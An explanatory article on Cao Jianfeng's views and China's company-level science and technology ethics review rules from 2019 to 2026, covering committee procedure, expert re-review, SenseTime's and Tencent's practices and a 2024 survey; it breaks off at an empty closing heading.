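# Cao Jianfeng on Science and Technology Ethics Review in Chinese Companies

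## Cao Jianfeng and China's move from ethics principles to company duties

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰, English name Jeff Cao) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about AI governance. His central claim is that ethics has to come first because law lags behind AI, and that people put this into practice mainly in technology companies. Chinese policy calls this principle "ethics first" (伦理先行), meaning that ethical requirements should precede research and development and then accompany it.

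Science and technology ethics (科技伦理) is the Chinese policy term for the values and norms that research and technology development must follow. It covers animal experiments and human embryo research as well as AI. In an ethics review, a committee assesses a project's ethical risks and can approve the project, require changes or refuse it. The committee belongs to the university, hospital, institute or company that does the work. Official texts call it a "science and technology ethics (review) committee", or ethics committee for short. Self-regulation means the rules and checks that companies or industry bodies adopt for themselves.

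Between 2019 and 2022, the Chinese authorities moved from publishing voluntary principles for AI developers to making companies responsible for managing ethics. Cao comments on that change, and for most of the period since 2015 he did so while working at a company.

### Career

Cao earned his doctorate in law at the University of International Business and Economics. From 2015 to 2026 he was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, the internet company's think tank. He is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianfeng Cao*. He sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and is vice-chair of the corresponding committee at Shenzhen's AI association. Fudan University published a report on the ethics of superintelligence in July 2026, and *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*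 (杨, 2026) lists him among the expert advisers.

A World Economic Forum profile from his Tencent years, *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, mentions his "contact with policy makers" alongside his industry experience and academic connections. That combination is common in the field. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) traces Chinese policy on ethical AI to a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and private companies, led by government actors. Cao has worked in companies and universities and done advisory work close to government. His time at Tencent, about eleven years, gave him first-hand knowledge of company self-regulation and some reason to think well of it.

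Tencent Research Institute has run a programme called "Tech for Good" (科技向善) since 2017, according to 腾讯研究院's *Tech for Good*, and the same four-character slogan appears in the central policy document of March 2022. This suggests that the people writing policy were close to the people it was aimed at, though it doesn't prove that Tencent put the slogan in the document.

### The argument for ethics first

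Cao attributes the call for "ethics first" largely to the law's increasingly visible lag behind AI. Chinese regulators have tended to write separate rules for each technology after it has started causing trouble, as they did with deepfakes. A product that fits none of the existing categories can escape these rules. Ethical norms can guide a project earlier, while a team is still deciding what to build and what data to use. Cao wants companies to apply these norms, with governments, industry associations, academics, users and the public also involved. He holds that in AI, "ethics first" mostly takes the form of company self-regulation, with the leading firms setting an example for the rest.

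China has regulated AI quickly, which seems to contradict the claim that "law lags behind". Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI later that year. Cao himself counts this speed among the strengths of the Chinese system, so the lag he has in mind must be narrower than an absence of law. He describes the regulations as mostly governing a system from outside, through the data it may use and the content it must avoid. They have much less to do with how developers build values into it, and this seems to be where he thinks law lags. His proposed remedy is value alignment, which means designing and training AI systems to behave in accordance with human values and intentions. The case for ethics first still stands on this narrower reading, though "law lags behind" describes the problem rather loosely.

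Another argument for new forms of ethics governance rests on the nature of the technology rather than the slowness of legislation. In *科技伦理治理要准确把握新科技革命及其伦理问题的新特点*, the Tsinghua University scholars 李 and 刘 argue that earlier machines replaced the work of human limbs, while digital technology and AI reach into perception and thought, and so into nearly every part of life. They conclude that ethical problems have become deeper and more varied, and that governing them takes new ideas.

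### Advice: the principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021

The first national documents on AI ethics were advisory. An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the *Governance Principles for New Generation AI: Developing Responsible AI* in 2019 and the more detailed *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* in 2021. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists six principles in the norms: human well-being, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The norms apply to management, research and development, supply, and use, and a large AI company does all four.

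Cao gives the two documents some weight even though neither carries penalties, because they show companies what the government expects and provide material for technical standards and internal company policies. He also points out that the vocabulary stayed steady from 2019 to 2021: AI should be human-centred, fair, safe, beneficial and "controllable". The last word reflects an official concern that people keep oversight of the systems. He concedes that the documents have no formal enforcement mechanism and depend on voluntary compliance. A company could endorse all six principles without changing its products, and no one had a duty to check.

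There is a little evidence that companies were acting before detailed rules required them to. In April 2023, three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023), observed in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* that a good number of AI companies had already begun setting up ethics committees voluntarily. That fits Cao's view of the principles as a signal. But by then a revised law and a central policy document had made that signal much stronger, and the lawyers' remark doesn't show whether the companies were responding to the principles, the law or the policy document.

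### Duty: the law revision of December 2021

In December 2021 China's legislature revised the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the basic statute on research and innovation. Cao considers the new ethics provisions a major highlight of the revision and divides them into two parts. The first deals in general terms with improving the national system of ethics governance. The second requires research institutes, universities, companies and public institutions to take primary responsibility for managing ethics, review the ethics of their scientific and technological activities, and stay within legal and ethical limits.

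The Chinese term for this responsibility is 主体责任. It means that the organisation doing the work must answer for it before any regulator steps in. The real change for AI companies was that they now had a statutory duty, whereas the 2019 and 2021 documents contained only advice.

The Han Kun lawyers returned to the subject in October 2023 with *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), which described the revised law and related policy documents as broad guidance with few provisions that could be put into practice. It also noted that ethics review in China had developed around life science and medicine, and that policymakers were now extending it to technology in general. Hospitals had long experience with ethics committees, while most software companies had none.

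Cao also points to local law. Shenzhen can experiment with legislation because it is a special economic zone, and its AI industry regulations require organisations to review the ethics and safety of AI products that might harm national interests, public safety, commercial order or individual rights. This requirement is closer to what a software company does than anything in the national statute, because it starts from the product and its effects.

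### The 2022 Opinions

The General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, which the state news agency Xinhua published on 20 March 2022. The Ministry of Science and Technology had released a draft in July 2021 under the title "Guiding Opinions". In a note to the 2025 English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translator treats the removal of "Guiding" as a downgrade in authority. This may be right, but the two bodies that issued the final text rank well above the ministry that released the draft.

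The Opinions begin by acknowledging that China's arrangements for governing ethics were incomplete and uneven across fields, and could no longer keep up with innovation. They then set five requirements for governance: ethics first, compliance with law, agile governance (adjusting rules quickly as risks change), attention to national conditions, and international cooperation. They also set out five ethical principles: research and technology should advance human well-being, respect the right to life, be fair, keep risks under reasonable control, and be open and transparent.

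Cao's version of "ethics first" only partly matches the official one. In the Opinions, the phrase means dealing with problems at their source and applying ethical requirements throughout research and development. This definition doesn't mention the slowness of law, and the next requirement is to speed up legislation. A later passage plans research from 2021 to 2025 into ethics laws for life science, medicine and AI, and calls for important ethical norms to become law in good time. The drafters seem to have seen ethics partly as a source of future laws. Cao could accept that, but his emphasis differs. He looks first to company self-regulation, while the Opinions pair "self-restraint" with institutional rules and put government departments in charge of supervising the committees.

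Companies have the same duties as universities and hospitals. They must set up regular working arrangements, look for ethical risks in their own projects and resolve them promptly. Any scientific or technological activity needs an ethical risk assessment or a review. Project leaders must stay within the scope the committee approved. The company must supervise projects throughout, follow high-risk work especially closely, and prepare for ethical incidents. If someone breaks the rules, the company investigates first.

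In CSET's English translation, the clause on committees requires organisations to establish one if they work in areas such as life science, medicine and AI, "or" if their research involves ethically sensitive areas, so every AI company would need one. The Chinese text, reproduced in the policy compilation *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, requires a committee only if the organisation works in such a field and its research touches an ethically sensitive area. A preceding sentence tells organisations in general to establish committees "in light of actual circumstances", which gives those that don't meet both conditions some discretion. Cao includes both conditions when he states the duty in full, but his shorter summaries refer only to innovating organisations setting up committees. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (赵, 2025) argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that only research in sensitive fields should trigger a mandatory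 review committee.

Even a company with a committee did not have to send it every project. The Opinions expressly require committee approval for work involving humans or laboratory animals, and an organisation unable to form its own committee must commission another organisation's. For other work, they require an "assessment or review" without specifying which. A developer training a model on text, with no human subjects, could plausibly have done only a risk assessment.

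The sanctions also reflect the document's origins in publicly funded science. Authorities, funders or employers can order a person to correct or stop the work, recover grants, withdraw honours, cancel professional qualifications, or bar the person from government-funded projects for a time, but the list includes no fines. A company that pays for its own research has little to fear from losing a grant, so the order to stop would affect it most. The authorities have much more power over research that uses public money. Hunan province's 2025 rules for its own research programmes, included in the same compilation, require all applicants, including companies, to have an ethics committee's approval before applying in the fields and types of research the rules cover. Officials reject applications without it.

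Cao describes the Opinions as a more comprehensive framework than the law and a solid foundation for putting ethics governance into practice. He lists six areas that they cover, which match the six parts of the document. The praise is fair for breadth. On the working details the drafters left a great deal for later:

- The Opinions do not define an "ethically sensitive" field, although the duty to form a committee turns on it.
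- They give no committee size, membership, voting rule or deadline for decisions.
- They leave the list of high-risk activities to the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, the body that coordinates the system, while already requiring registration of those activities and a second look by outside experts at the committees' findings.
- They ask officials only to "explore" certification of committees and specialist or regional review centres, and to build up mutual recognition of review results gradually.

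Chinese commentators saw the gap at the time. In *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考*, 操, 王 and 吕 started from the Opinions but still listed better review and supervision among the four things China needed to work on. Ten central bodies supplied much of the missing procedure in the 2023 Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review. The first article of the Measures cites the revised law and the Opinions as their basis. Separate trial rules for AI came out in April 2026, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

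Some of the items marked for exploration have taken longer. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry was still preparing a centre to conduct AI ethics reviews and advise companies. The authorities have also kept issuing guidance alongside the duties. The Opinions had called for guidelines in key fields, and 南方网's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026) announced a new set on 1 December 2026 for companies and laboratories developing intelligent robots.

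## How an ethics review runs under the 2023 and 2026 rules

The 2023 Measures supply most of the procedure that the 2022 Opinions left out, and they cover every field, from embryo experiments to software. Ten central bodies signed them on 7 September 2023, the science ministry published them on 8 October, and they took effect on 1 December. The 2026 measures add rules for AI but rely on the 2023 Measures for much of the procedure, so an AI company has to read both.

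### Which projects need a review

A company starts with a risk assessment of the project, using a method that its ethics committee has written. The project leader must apply for a review if the project falls into any of four categories:

- research on people, including tests, surveys and observation, and any use of human biological samples or personal data;
- research on laboratory animals;
- work that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
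- other work for which laws or national rules require a review.

Under the Opinions, a developer training a model on text could plausibly have stopped at the risk assessment. That is harder under the 2023 Measures, because a model that learns from users' messages uses personal data, and one that doesn't may still affect public order. But the company itself decides which projects enter the process, and no outsider checks the ones it leaves out.

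### The committee

As under the Opinions, an organisation must set up a committee if it works in a field such as AI and its research touches an "ethically sensitive" field. Other organisations that need reviews may set one up if their circumstances call for it. The closing chapter defines "ethical risk" and "minimal risk" but not "ethically sensitive", so that condition is as vague as it was in 2022. A company without a committee, or with one that can't handle the case, must commission another qualified committee in writing.

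A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists and experts in fields such as ethics and law. It must include both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. The Measures set no minimum number of outsiders, so one appears to be enough. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The company provides staff, offices and money, and must protect the committee's independence. The company must register the committee's membership, charter and working rules on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and reports on the committee's work by 31 March each year.

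### From application to decision

Applicants describe the project's purpose, plan, funding and likely risks, how they will control those risks, and how they will respond to emergencies. They also declare conflicts of interest, explain where their data came from, attach consent forms and promise in writing to follow ethical requirements. If anything is missing, the committee must list all the gaps together.

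The committee normally reviews a project at a meeting of at least five members, including outside members and people with the required kinds of expertise. It can question the applicant and invite advisers, who don't vote. It considers whether the project has scientific and social value, whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether the emergency plan would work. For projects that use data and algorithms, it also checks that data handling is lawful, that the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that users' rights are fully protected.

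The committee can approve the project, approve it subject to changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse it. A decision needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the members present, so if five members of a seven-member committee attend, four can approve a project. The committee normally has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend that in special cases. Under the Measures, an applicant who disagrees with the decision can appeal only to the same committee.

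After approving a project, the committee checks it again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. The project leader must report any change in the plan or the circumstances that might alter the risks.

The rules provide two shorter procedures. In the first, the chair can give a case to two or more members if the risk is minimal, if an approved plan has changed only slightly, or if a follow-up concerns a project without major changes. Minimal risk means risk no greater than the ordinary risks of daily life or a health check-up. The case goes to a full meeting if the members reach a negative finding, have doubts or disagree, or if a member requests it. The second, an emergency procedure generally limited to 72 hours, is for situations such as public emergencies. A product launch date would be unlikely to qualify, and the Measures forbid anyone to use urgency as a reason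 for lower standards.

### Expert re-review

Some projects need a second review (专家复核), which the authorities organise. The 2023 Measures list seven kinds. Four concern biology and medicine, such as creating new species or implanting brain–computer interfaces to treat illness. The other three concern AI, and in close translation they cover research and development of:

- "human–machine fusion systems" (人机融合系统) with "a relatively strong influence" on people's subjective behaviour, psychology and emotions, and life and health;
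- "algorithm models, applications and systems" with the capacity to mobilise public opinion and society and to guide social consciousness;
- automated decision-making systems that are "highly autonomous" and meant for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The Chinese text joins the effects in the fusion item with "and", as does the English in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. CSET used "or" when translating the same item from the 2025 draft of the AI rules. If "and" is read strictly, the item would not cover a system that affected emotions but not physical health. The broader "or" reading seems more likely because the Chinese list ends with "etc.", but the wording is ambiguous.

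The company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. If it is, the committee reviews the project first, and the company then applies to the provincial authority or the relevant ministry. That body appoints at least five experts, none of whom may have sat on the company's committee. They judge whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and is reasonable, and answer yes or no. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, not just two-thirds of those at a meeting. The authority generally replies within 30 days, and the committee bases its final decision on that reply.

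A listed project can therefore take about two months to clear, even without extensions. The company must register the project within 30 days of approval, and the committee checks on it at least every six months. The authorities can waive re-review where a project already needs a government approval that includes ethical conditions.

### Penalties

Companies and their staff are liable if they obtain approval by fraud, start work without it, go beyond its scope or obstruct a review. Starting a listed project without both reviews is a separate violation. Committee members are liable for helping a company cheat, abusing their position or neglecting their duties. The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to other laws and regulations, with civil or criminal liability where it applies.

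The company is the first to investigate a violation by its own people. If the suspect is the company itself or its head, the authority above the company investigates. If there is no such authority, as would be usual for a private company, the provincial science department investigates.

### What the 2026 AI measures change

The 2026 AI measures are dated 20 March and took effect when issued. The public announcement came in early April, and Xinhua reported it on 3 April in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Under these rules, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads on AI ethics, while the science ministry keeps overall charge of ethics supervision. According to the industry ministry's explanation of the rules (2026), the 2023 Measures are the general framework, and the 2026 measures adapt it to AI. The 2023 Measures and other relevant laws apply to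 anything the AI measures don't cover. For example, the two-thirds majority rule appears only in the 2023 Measures.

The final 2026 rules require ethics committees "in accordance with" the relevant article of the 2023 Measures, which limits the duty to organisations working in an ethically sensitive field. Geopolitechs' commentary overstates the duty by applying it to every company that develops AI. The August 2025 draft had no such limit and required a committee from any organisation with the necessary means. The change makes sense, because the draft would have covered a rich company doing harmless work but not a poor one doing risky work. However, the rules now depend on the term "ethically sensitive", which is undefined.

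The application for ethics review now has to describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods, intended products and expected users. The draft also required an assessment of the risks from "misuse, and abuse", but the final version requires only an assessment of the risks from the expected use. A committee can still request more under the 2023 Measures, but the company doesn't have to raise misuse unless asked.

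**The review criteria** are more specific to AI. There are six:

- Human well-being: the project has scientific and social value, and its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: the company has sensible standards for choosing training data and takes steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), which Geopolitechs connects with ride-hailing and food-delivery work.
- Controllability and trustworthiness: the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, users can intervene in its basic operation, and the company has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
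- Transparency: the company reasonably discloses what the system is for, how it works and what the risks are, and uses technical means to make it easier to explain.
- Traceable responsibility: logs record what happened to the data, algorithms and models at every stage, and staff have suitable qualifications.
- Privacy: the company protects private data throughout collection, storage and use.

Privacy and human well-being now each have their own heading, whereas the draft had none for privacy and put well-being in a final catch-all item. Cao thinks Chinese regulation neglects the values a model has learned. No criterion directly covers them, although the criteria on training data and user control come close.

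Several procedural details have also changed. The listed decisions are now approval, changes followed by another review, and refusal. The list is open-ended, but it no longer includes "approve subject to changes". (Geopolitechs' English translation mistakenly includes "approval after modification".) Applicants have three working days to appeal, and a committee that accepts their grounds has seven working days to decide again. In an emergency, the committee generally has 36 hours to finish its part before a re-review.

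The re-review list for AI has the same three items as before, but the exemption is worded more broadly. It now expressly covers systems that companies register or file with the authorities under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, provided that ethical compliance is part of that process. Recommendation services able to mobilise public opinion already have to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, as the Han Kun lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. If the authorities treat those filings as including ethics, many of the listed systems that can mobilise public opinion may never reach an expert panel.

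The penalty provisions now cite the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, as well as the law on scientific progress, which was the only one the draft named. The first three allow fines on companies, but a missed review would presumably still have to violate one of them before a company could be fined.

### Service centres and the 2026 pilot

A company without its own committee can now take an AI project to an outside "AI ethics review and service centre" (服务中心). Provincial authorities and ministries can set these up within existing organisations. The centres must employ full-time specialists, and they offer reviews, re-reviews, training and advice. The final text bars a centre from both reviewing and re-reviewing the same project, which the draft did not. It doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on a project and then reviewing it.

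The industry ministry set up a pilot to test the arrangements. It began with provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that provincial authorities nominated one or two cities each for a pilot period of 1 June to 30 November 2026. The plan called for more than five technical standards, a database of risk cases and at least three expert re-reviews of high-risk projects. Lessons from the re-reviews would be used to update the list.

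As of 26 August, the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, 新京报 (2026) reported from a press conference. Vice-minister Xin Guobin spoke at the conference, according to 成都商报 (2026). The scheduled period has now ended, and under the plan the cities next submit summary reports for evaluation.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank, plans its own review centre. Its technology ethics researchers meant to speed up the work in the second half of 2026, MLex reported on 20 August, citing a presentation by their deputy head, Bi Chunli.

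### An invented example: a companionship chatbot

Suppose a private company with sixty employees is developing a chatbot for adults who live alone. The chatbot remembers earlier conversations, takes on a personality the user chooses, and learns from test users' chats.

The chatbot almost certainly needs a review. The chats are personal data, and a user who becomes dependent on the chatbot, or confides suicidal thoughts to it, could come to harm.

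Because the company works in AI, it must have a committee if emotional companionship is an ethically sensitive field. The re-review list mentions psychology and emotions, which suggests that it is. The company could argue that the list and the committee duty are separate provisions, and neither text rules this out. If it decides not to set up a committee, it still needs a review, which it can commission from a service centre.

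In its application, the company describes its model, its tests, its intended users and the source of the chats. Other rules, on human-like AI services, have been in force since 15 July 2026 and require a provider to get users' separate consent to train on such data, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. The same rules ban virtual partners for minors. But a company that names adults as its expected users might leave out the risk of teenagers using the service, and the committee would then have to raise it.

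**What would the committee look at?** For emotional AI, 段 and colleagues put the most weight on human well-being and controllability, especially harm to mental health and emotional manipulation. The criteria can conflict. Detailed logs would help establish what went wrong after a user came to harm, but they would also preserve intimate conversations. The company might ask for the simplified procedure, arguing that chatting is an everyday activity. If either of the two reviewers had doubts, the case would go to a full meeting. Suppose the committee there asks for a better response to users in crisis and reviews the project again.

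**Is it on the re-review list?** Here the rules leave the most room for argument:

- An app on a phone may not be a "human–machine fusion system". Neither text defines the term, and in the 2023 list it comes directly after implanted brain–computer interfaces, which suggests a closer physical connection. The effects described in the item, however, fit a companion chatbot very well.
- Private conversations don't obviously mobilise public opinion. The case would change if the chatbot had millions of users and steered them towards the same views.
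- The chatbot makes few decisions with physical consequences. But the rules on human-like services require a provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact when necessary if a user's life or health is clearly at serious risk. If the software made that choice alone, the item on autonomous decisions might apply.

段 and colleagues think that human-like AI is "very likely" to be on the list, though their example for the fusion item is a companion robot, not an app. The company's committee or service centre would have to decide. Sending the project for re-review is the cautious choice and adds perhaps a month.

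**The company's filing might replace the re-review.** 段 and colleagues illustrate the exemption with nearly the same case, in which a company completes its security assessment, files its algorithm and then skips the expert panel. They keep the condition that the filing process must include ethical requirements. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file, but the 2026 AI measures contain no such clause. The company would need to ask the authority whether its filing counts.

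After approval, the committee checks the project at least every six months if it is on the list, and generally at least every 12 months if it isn't. If the company then gives the chatbot a realistic voice and users start talking to it for much longer, the project leader must report the change in risk. A major change requires a new review, and another re-review if the project is on the list. If the company doesn't report the change and goes beyond what the committee approved, it violates the rules even though the original approval was sound.

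## What Chinese companies have set up

According to Cao, large Chinese technology companies have begun to publish AI ethics principles, set up internal bodies such as ethics committees, review their AI work for ethical or safety risks, publish transparency reports, and build technical tools for problems such as deepfakes. SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI software company known for computer vision, has documented all five practices. It wrote those documents itself, so they are better evidence of how it designed the practices than of how well they work.

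### Published principles

Tencent's principles go by the name "ARCC". Pony Ma, its chairman and chief executive, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, dean of Tencent Research Institute, made the acronym, which sounds like "ark", as Tencent Research Institute explains on an undated web page. A set of slides, Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), goes into more detail:

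- Available: as many people as possible should benefit from AI, and developers should use accurate, representative data and correct for bias.
- Reliable: systems should withstand cyberattacks, pass rigorous tests and protect privacy.
- Comprehensible: people should get an explanation of decisions that AI makes or assists, and be able to challenge them.
- Controllable: people stay in charge, the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and any future artificial general intelligence serves humanity.

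A product team could endorse most of Tencent's principles without changing anything. The point about explanations is more definite, because Tencent offers them "where appropriate" and rules out publishing the complete algorithm. The wording of the reliability principle also varies, with "political security" on the undated page and "social" instead of "political" in the slides.

The slides recommend "ethics by design" as the way to achieve "value-aligned" AI. Cao, who now argues for value alignment, was then a researcher at the institute, but the slides don't name their author.

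SenseTime has three principles: AI should put people first, stay under human control and support sustainable development. The company has acknowledged that principles are easier to adopt than to apply. In its 2022 report on ethics governance, it cited IBM research which found that more than half of organisations had endorsed common principles of AI ethics, but fewer than a quarter had put them into practice.

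Companies also make pledges together. Cao cites three documents from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA): the AI Industry Self-Discipline Convention, the AI Safety Commitments and the Trustworthy AI Operational Guidelines. He adds two from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing AI Principles and the Declaration of AI Industry Responsibility. These documents commit companies to fairness, transparency, user safety and avoiding misuse. Regulators have endorsed the effort, but all of it is voluntary. AI companies also help run the alliance. SenseTime became a deputy head of the alliance's technology ethics working group in January 2024, according to the company's handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025).

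### Ethics committees

SenseTime formed its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, more than three years before the 2023 Measures. In 2022 the committee had six members and reported to the board of directors. Four were executives with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics, and two were outside experts. The four executives could approve a project at a meeting of all six members under the two-thirds rule that the Measures later introduced, even if both outside experts voted against it.

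The Measures now require at least seven members, so a committee of six would be too small. In the December 2025 handbook, SenseTime describes the members as executives and experts from industry and universities but doesn't say how many there are. The chair is Zhang Wang, a company vice-president. SenseTime has probably enlarged the committee, because in January 2025 it passed a pilot certification for ethics committees launched by the science ministry and the market regulator. The 2022 Opinions had asked officials to explore such a scheme. The certification provides some outside confirmation that the committee exists and has working rules, but it covers a "management system", which normally means an organisation's procedures, not the quality of its individual decisions.

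Tencent's documents are less informative. An "ethical board" appears on the undated page only in a list of potential mechanisms against bias, and "ethical review" appears in the same way in the 2020 slides. Neither document identifies a body that reviews Tencent's products, so they don't show what review body, if any, the company has today. Tencent very likely needs a committee under the current rules, because the slides list a medical AI laboratory working on diagnosis, which is ethically sensitive on almost any reading.

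### Reviews and risk ratings

SenseTime rates each product from E0 to E4 and gives riskier products more attention. In 2022 it described the five levels as no risk, low risk, medium risk, high risk and prohibited. The rating depends on how far the product could affect safety, personal rights, fair competition, public security and the environment. In 2021 the company also broke its three principles down into 11 headings, such as privacy, bias and accountability, and then into 36 specific indicators. It did this to make reviews depend less on one person's judgement.

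In the December 2025 handbook, SenseTime sets out a review in three stages:

1. When a team proposes a product, it opens a ticket on the company's security operations platform and fills in an ethics checklist. Reviewers on what SenseTime calls the "ethics side" then rate the product. If they rate it E4, the team must change the design or drop it.
2. Before release, the team answers a further checklist that the reviewers chose when they rated the product. If the product fails, the team makes changes or supplies more information, and the reviewers look again. The team can release it only once it passes.
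3. After release, the reviewers follow up all E3 products and some E2 products. They can ask the team for documents or for help in questioning customers and users.

The company can also halt a product in development or withdraw one that is already in use.

On paper, SenseTime has a real process in which someone can refuse a product, but it is hard to match this process to the review that the law requires. The flow chart has only a "business side" and an "ethics side", so it doesn't show which decisions the full committee votes on and which the staff make alone. The handbook also doesn't link the E ratings to the national list of projects that need expert re-review. The process starts with a proposed product, but the 2023 Measures also cover research, such as training a model before anyone has planned a product around it.

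SenseTime's own accounts don't fully match either. Its sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), has a chart of product safety checks that lists the ethics review only at the design stage. The chairman's letter in the same report refers to ethics reviews throughout the product process, which is closer to the handbook.

SenseTime stated in 2022 that all its AI products had to go through review when proposed, when released and while in operation. The most important gap is that neither the 2022 report nor the 2025 handbook gives the number of products reviewed, changed or refused. Without these totals, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have ever used the E4 rating, or how often teams have had to redesign a product.

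### Transparency reports

The fourth practice Cao describes is publishing material such as articles on AI ethics, information about algorithms, and formal reports. SenseTime has published all three. In its annual ethics report for 2023, *商汤大模型伦理原则与实践白皮书* (2023), the company said it wanted society to understand and supervise its ethics work.

The report describes tests of five generative AI products. For the chatbot SenseChat, testers scored the quality of its answers and looked for factual and logical errors. They reworded questions to see whether the answers stayed consistent, tried to extract private information, and probed its responses on politically and ethically sensitive subjects. SenseTime concluded that its products handled risks well compared with the main similar models. It disclosed the results only to selected parties, for security reasons. SenseTime has good reason to keep the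 test questions secret, but publishing overall scores would give an attacker little help.

A research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University co-published the report. SenseTime and the university had set up the centre together in 2021, so the centre's involvement isn't an independent check.

SenseTime now lists a public report on its ethics reviews and management among its goals for 2026–27. That report could supply the missing numbers if it covers refusals and changes as well as the procedure. In its 2025 sustainability report, the company says it has participated in more than 80 AI ethics standards. This is evidence of influence over the rules, but it provides little information about what happened to any product.

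### Technical tools

In 2023 SenseTime launched SenseTrust, a set of tools for checking data, models and AI-generated content. Some hide personal details in training data, such as faces and number plates. Others look for "poisoned" data, which an attacker has altered to plant a fault in the model. A testing platform checks models for back doors, unfairness and vulnerability to attack. SenseTrust can also detect deepfakes in images and video and add invisible watermarks that software can read.

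SenseTime reported more than 99% accuracy on standard deepfake test sets and stated that over ten banks were using its detection system. Both claims are the company's own, and the system may be less accurate on new methods of forgery. The banks' reported use suggests that the tool had paying customers, which gives a company a stronger reason to maintain it than an ethics policy alone.

Cao also counts privacy-preserving methods among the technical tools. One is federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their raw data. Tencent Research Institute recommended it in its 2020 slides as a way to build values into AI.

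Tools can influence a model in ways a committee can't. SenseTime used the 2023 test results in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which feedback on a model's answers shapes its later behaviour. This comes close to what Cao means by value alignment, although the company was testing for political sensitivity as well as ethics. It continued this work in 2025, upgrading its safety tests for generative AI products and assessing the products before launch.

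### What outsiders have measured

Researchers outside the companies have mostly counted policies and committees rather than measured the effects of reviews. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) covers 200 influential technology companies worldwide. It reports that 41 of them had ethical AI committees or similar bodies in 2024, up from 19 in 2023, and 71 had public AI principles, up from 52. It found much less information on how companies applied the principles. These global figures are based on what companies disclose, so they would leave out any committee that a company kept private.

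The most useful evidence on China is a survey of 313 organisations by Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao, published as *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (2026). It covered 99 universities, 72 research institutes, 53 medical institutions and 89 companies, all of which had taken on national research projects in biomedicine and public health since 2016. Between May and July 2024, someone responsible for the ethics committee or ethics office at each organisation answered a questionnaire on rules, committees and reviews, training, risk monitoring and contact with outside bodies.

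The companies were far behind on formal arrangements. Some of the percentages below come from dividing the counts that Xia and colleagues give:

| Share of organisations that had… | Universities | Research institutes | Medical institutions | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ethics rules | 95% | 86% | 100% | 53% |
| An ethics committee | 87% | 78% | 100% | 19% |
| A committee of at least seven members | 77% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
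| Active risk assessment | 93% | 97% | 100% | 94% |
| A system for monitoring ethical risks | 94% | 89% | 100% | 75% |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had an ethics committee, and 13 of those committees had fewer than seven members, the legal minimum. Most of the companies' existing rules concerned experiments on people or animals. The companies generally lacked rules for a committee, for reviewing a project from start to finish or for handling emergencies.

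The risk assessment figure looks much better and is the closest result to a rate for reviews. But it covers any active effort to judge risks, including a check before a project starts or a plan for emergencies, so a company could answer yes even if no one independent of the project had looked at it. Respondents also worked on ethics at the organisations they described, which may have made their answers more favourable.

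Training was more common than committees. Every medical institution and 82% of the organisations overall had provided some, but more than 30% of the companies never had. Over a fifth of all the organisations trained people less than once a year. Most relied on lectures, internal publicity and reading policy documents, and gave people little practice in reviewing realistic cases.

These results need care when applied to AI, because the sample came from biomedical research and the survey began only five months after the 2023 Measures took effect. A company without a committee wasn't necessarily breaking the rules, since not every company needs its own. Even so, these companies worked in a field with long experience of ethics review and had won national research projects. A typical software company, with neither advantage, could easily have been further behind, so SenseTime is a poor guide to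 what ordinary companies do.

Cao expects leading companies to set an example, but others can follow it only if they learn what the leaders do. Professional associations are an obvious place to learn this, but only one of the 89 companies that Xia and colleagues surveyed had discussed ethics governance with such an association.

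## Where Cao finds the system weak and what he would add

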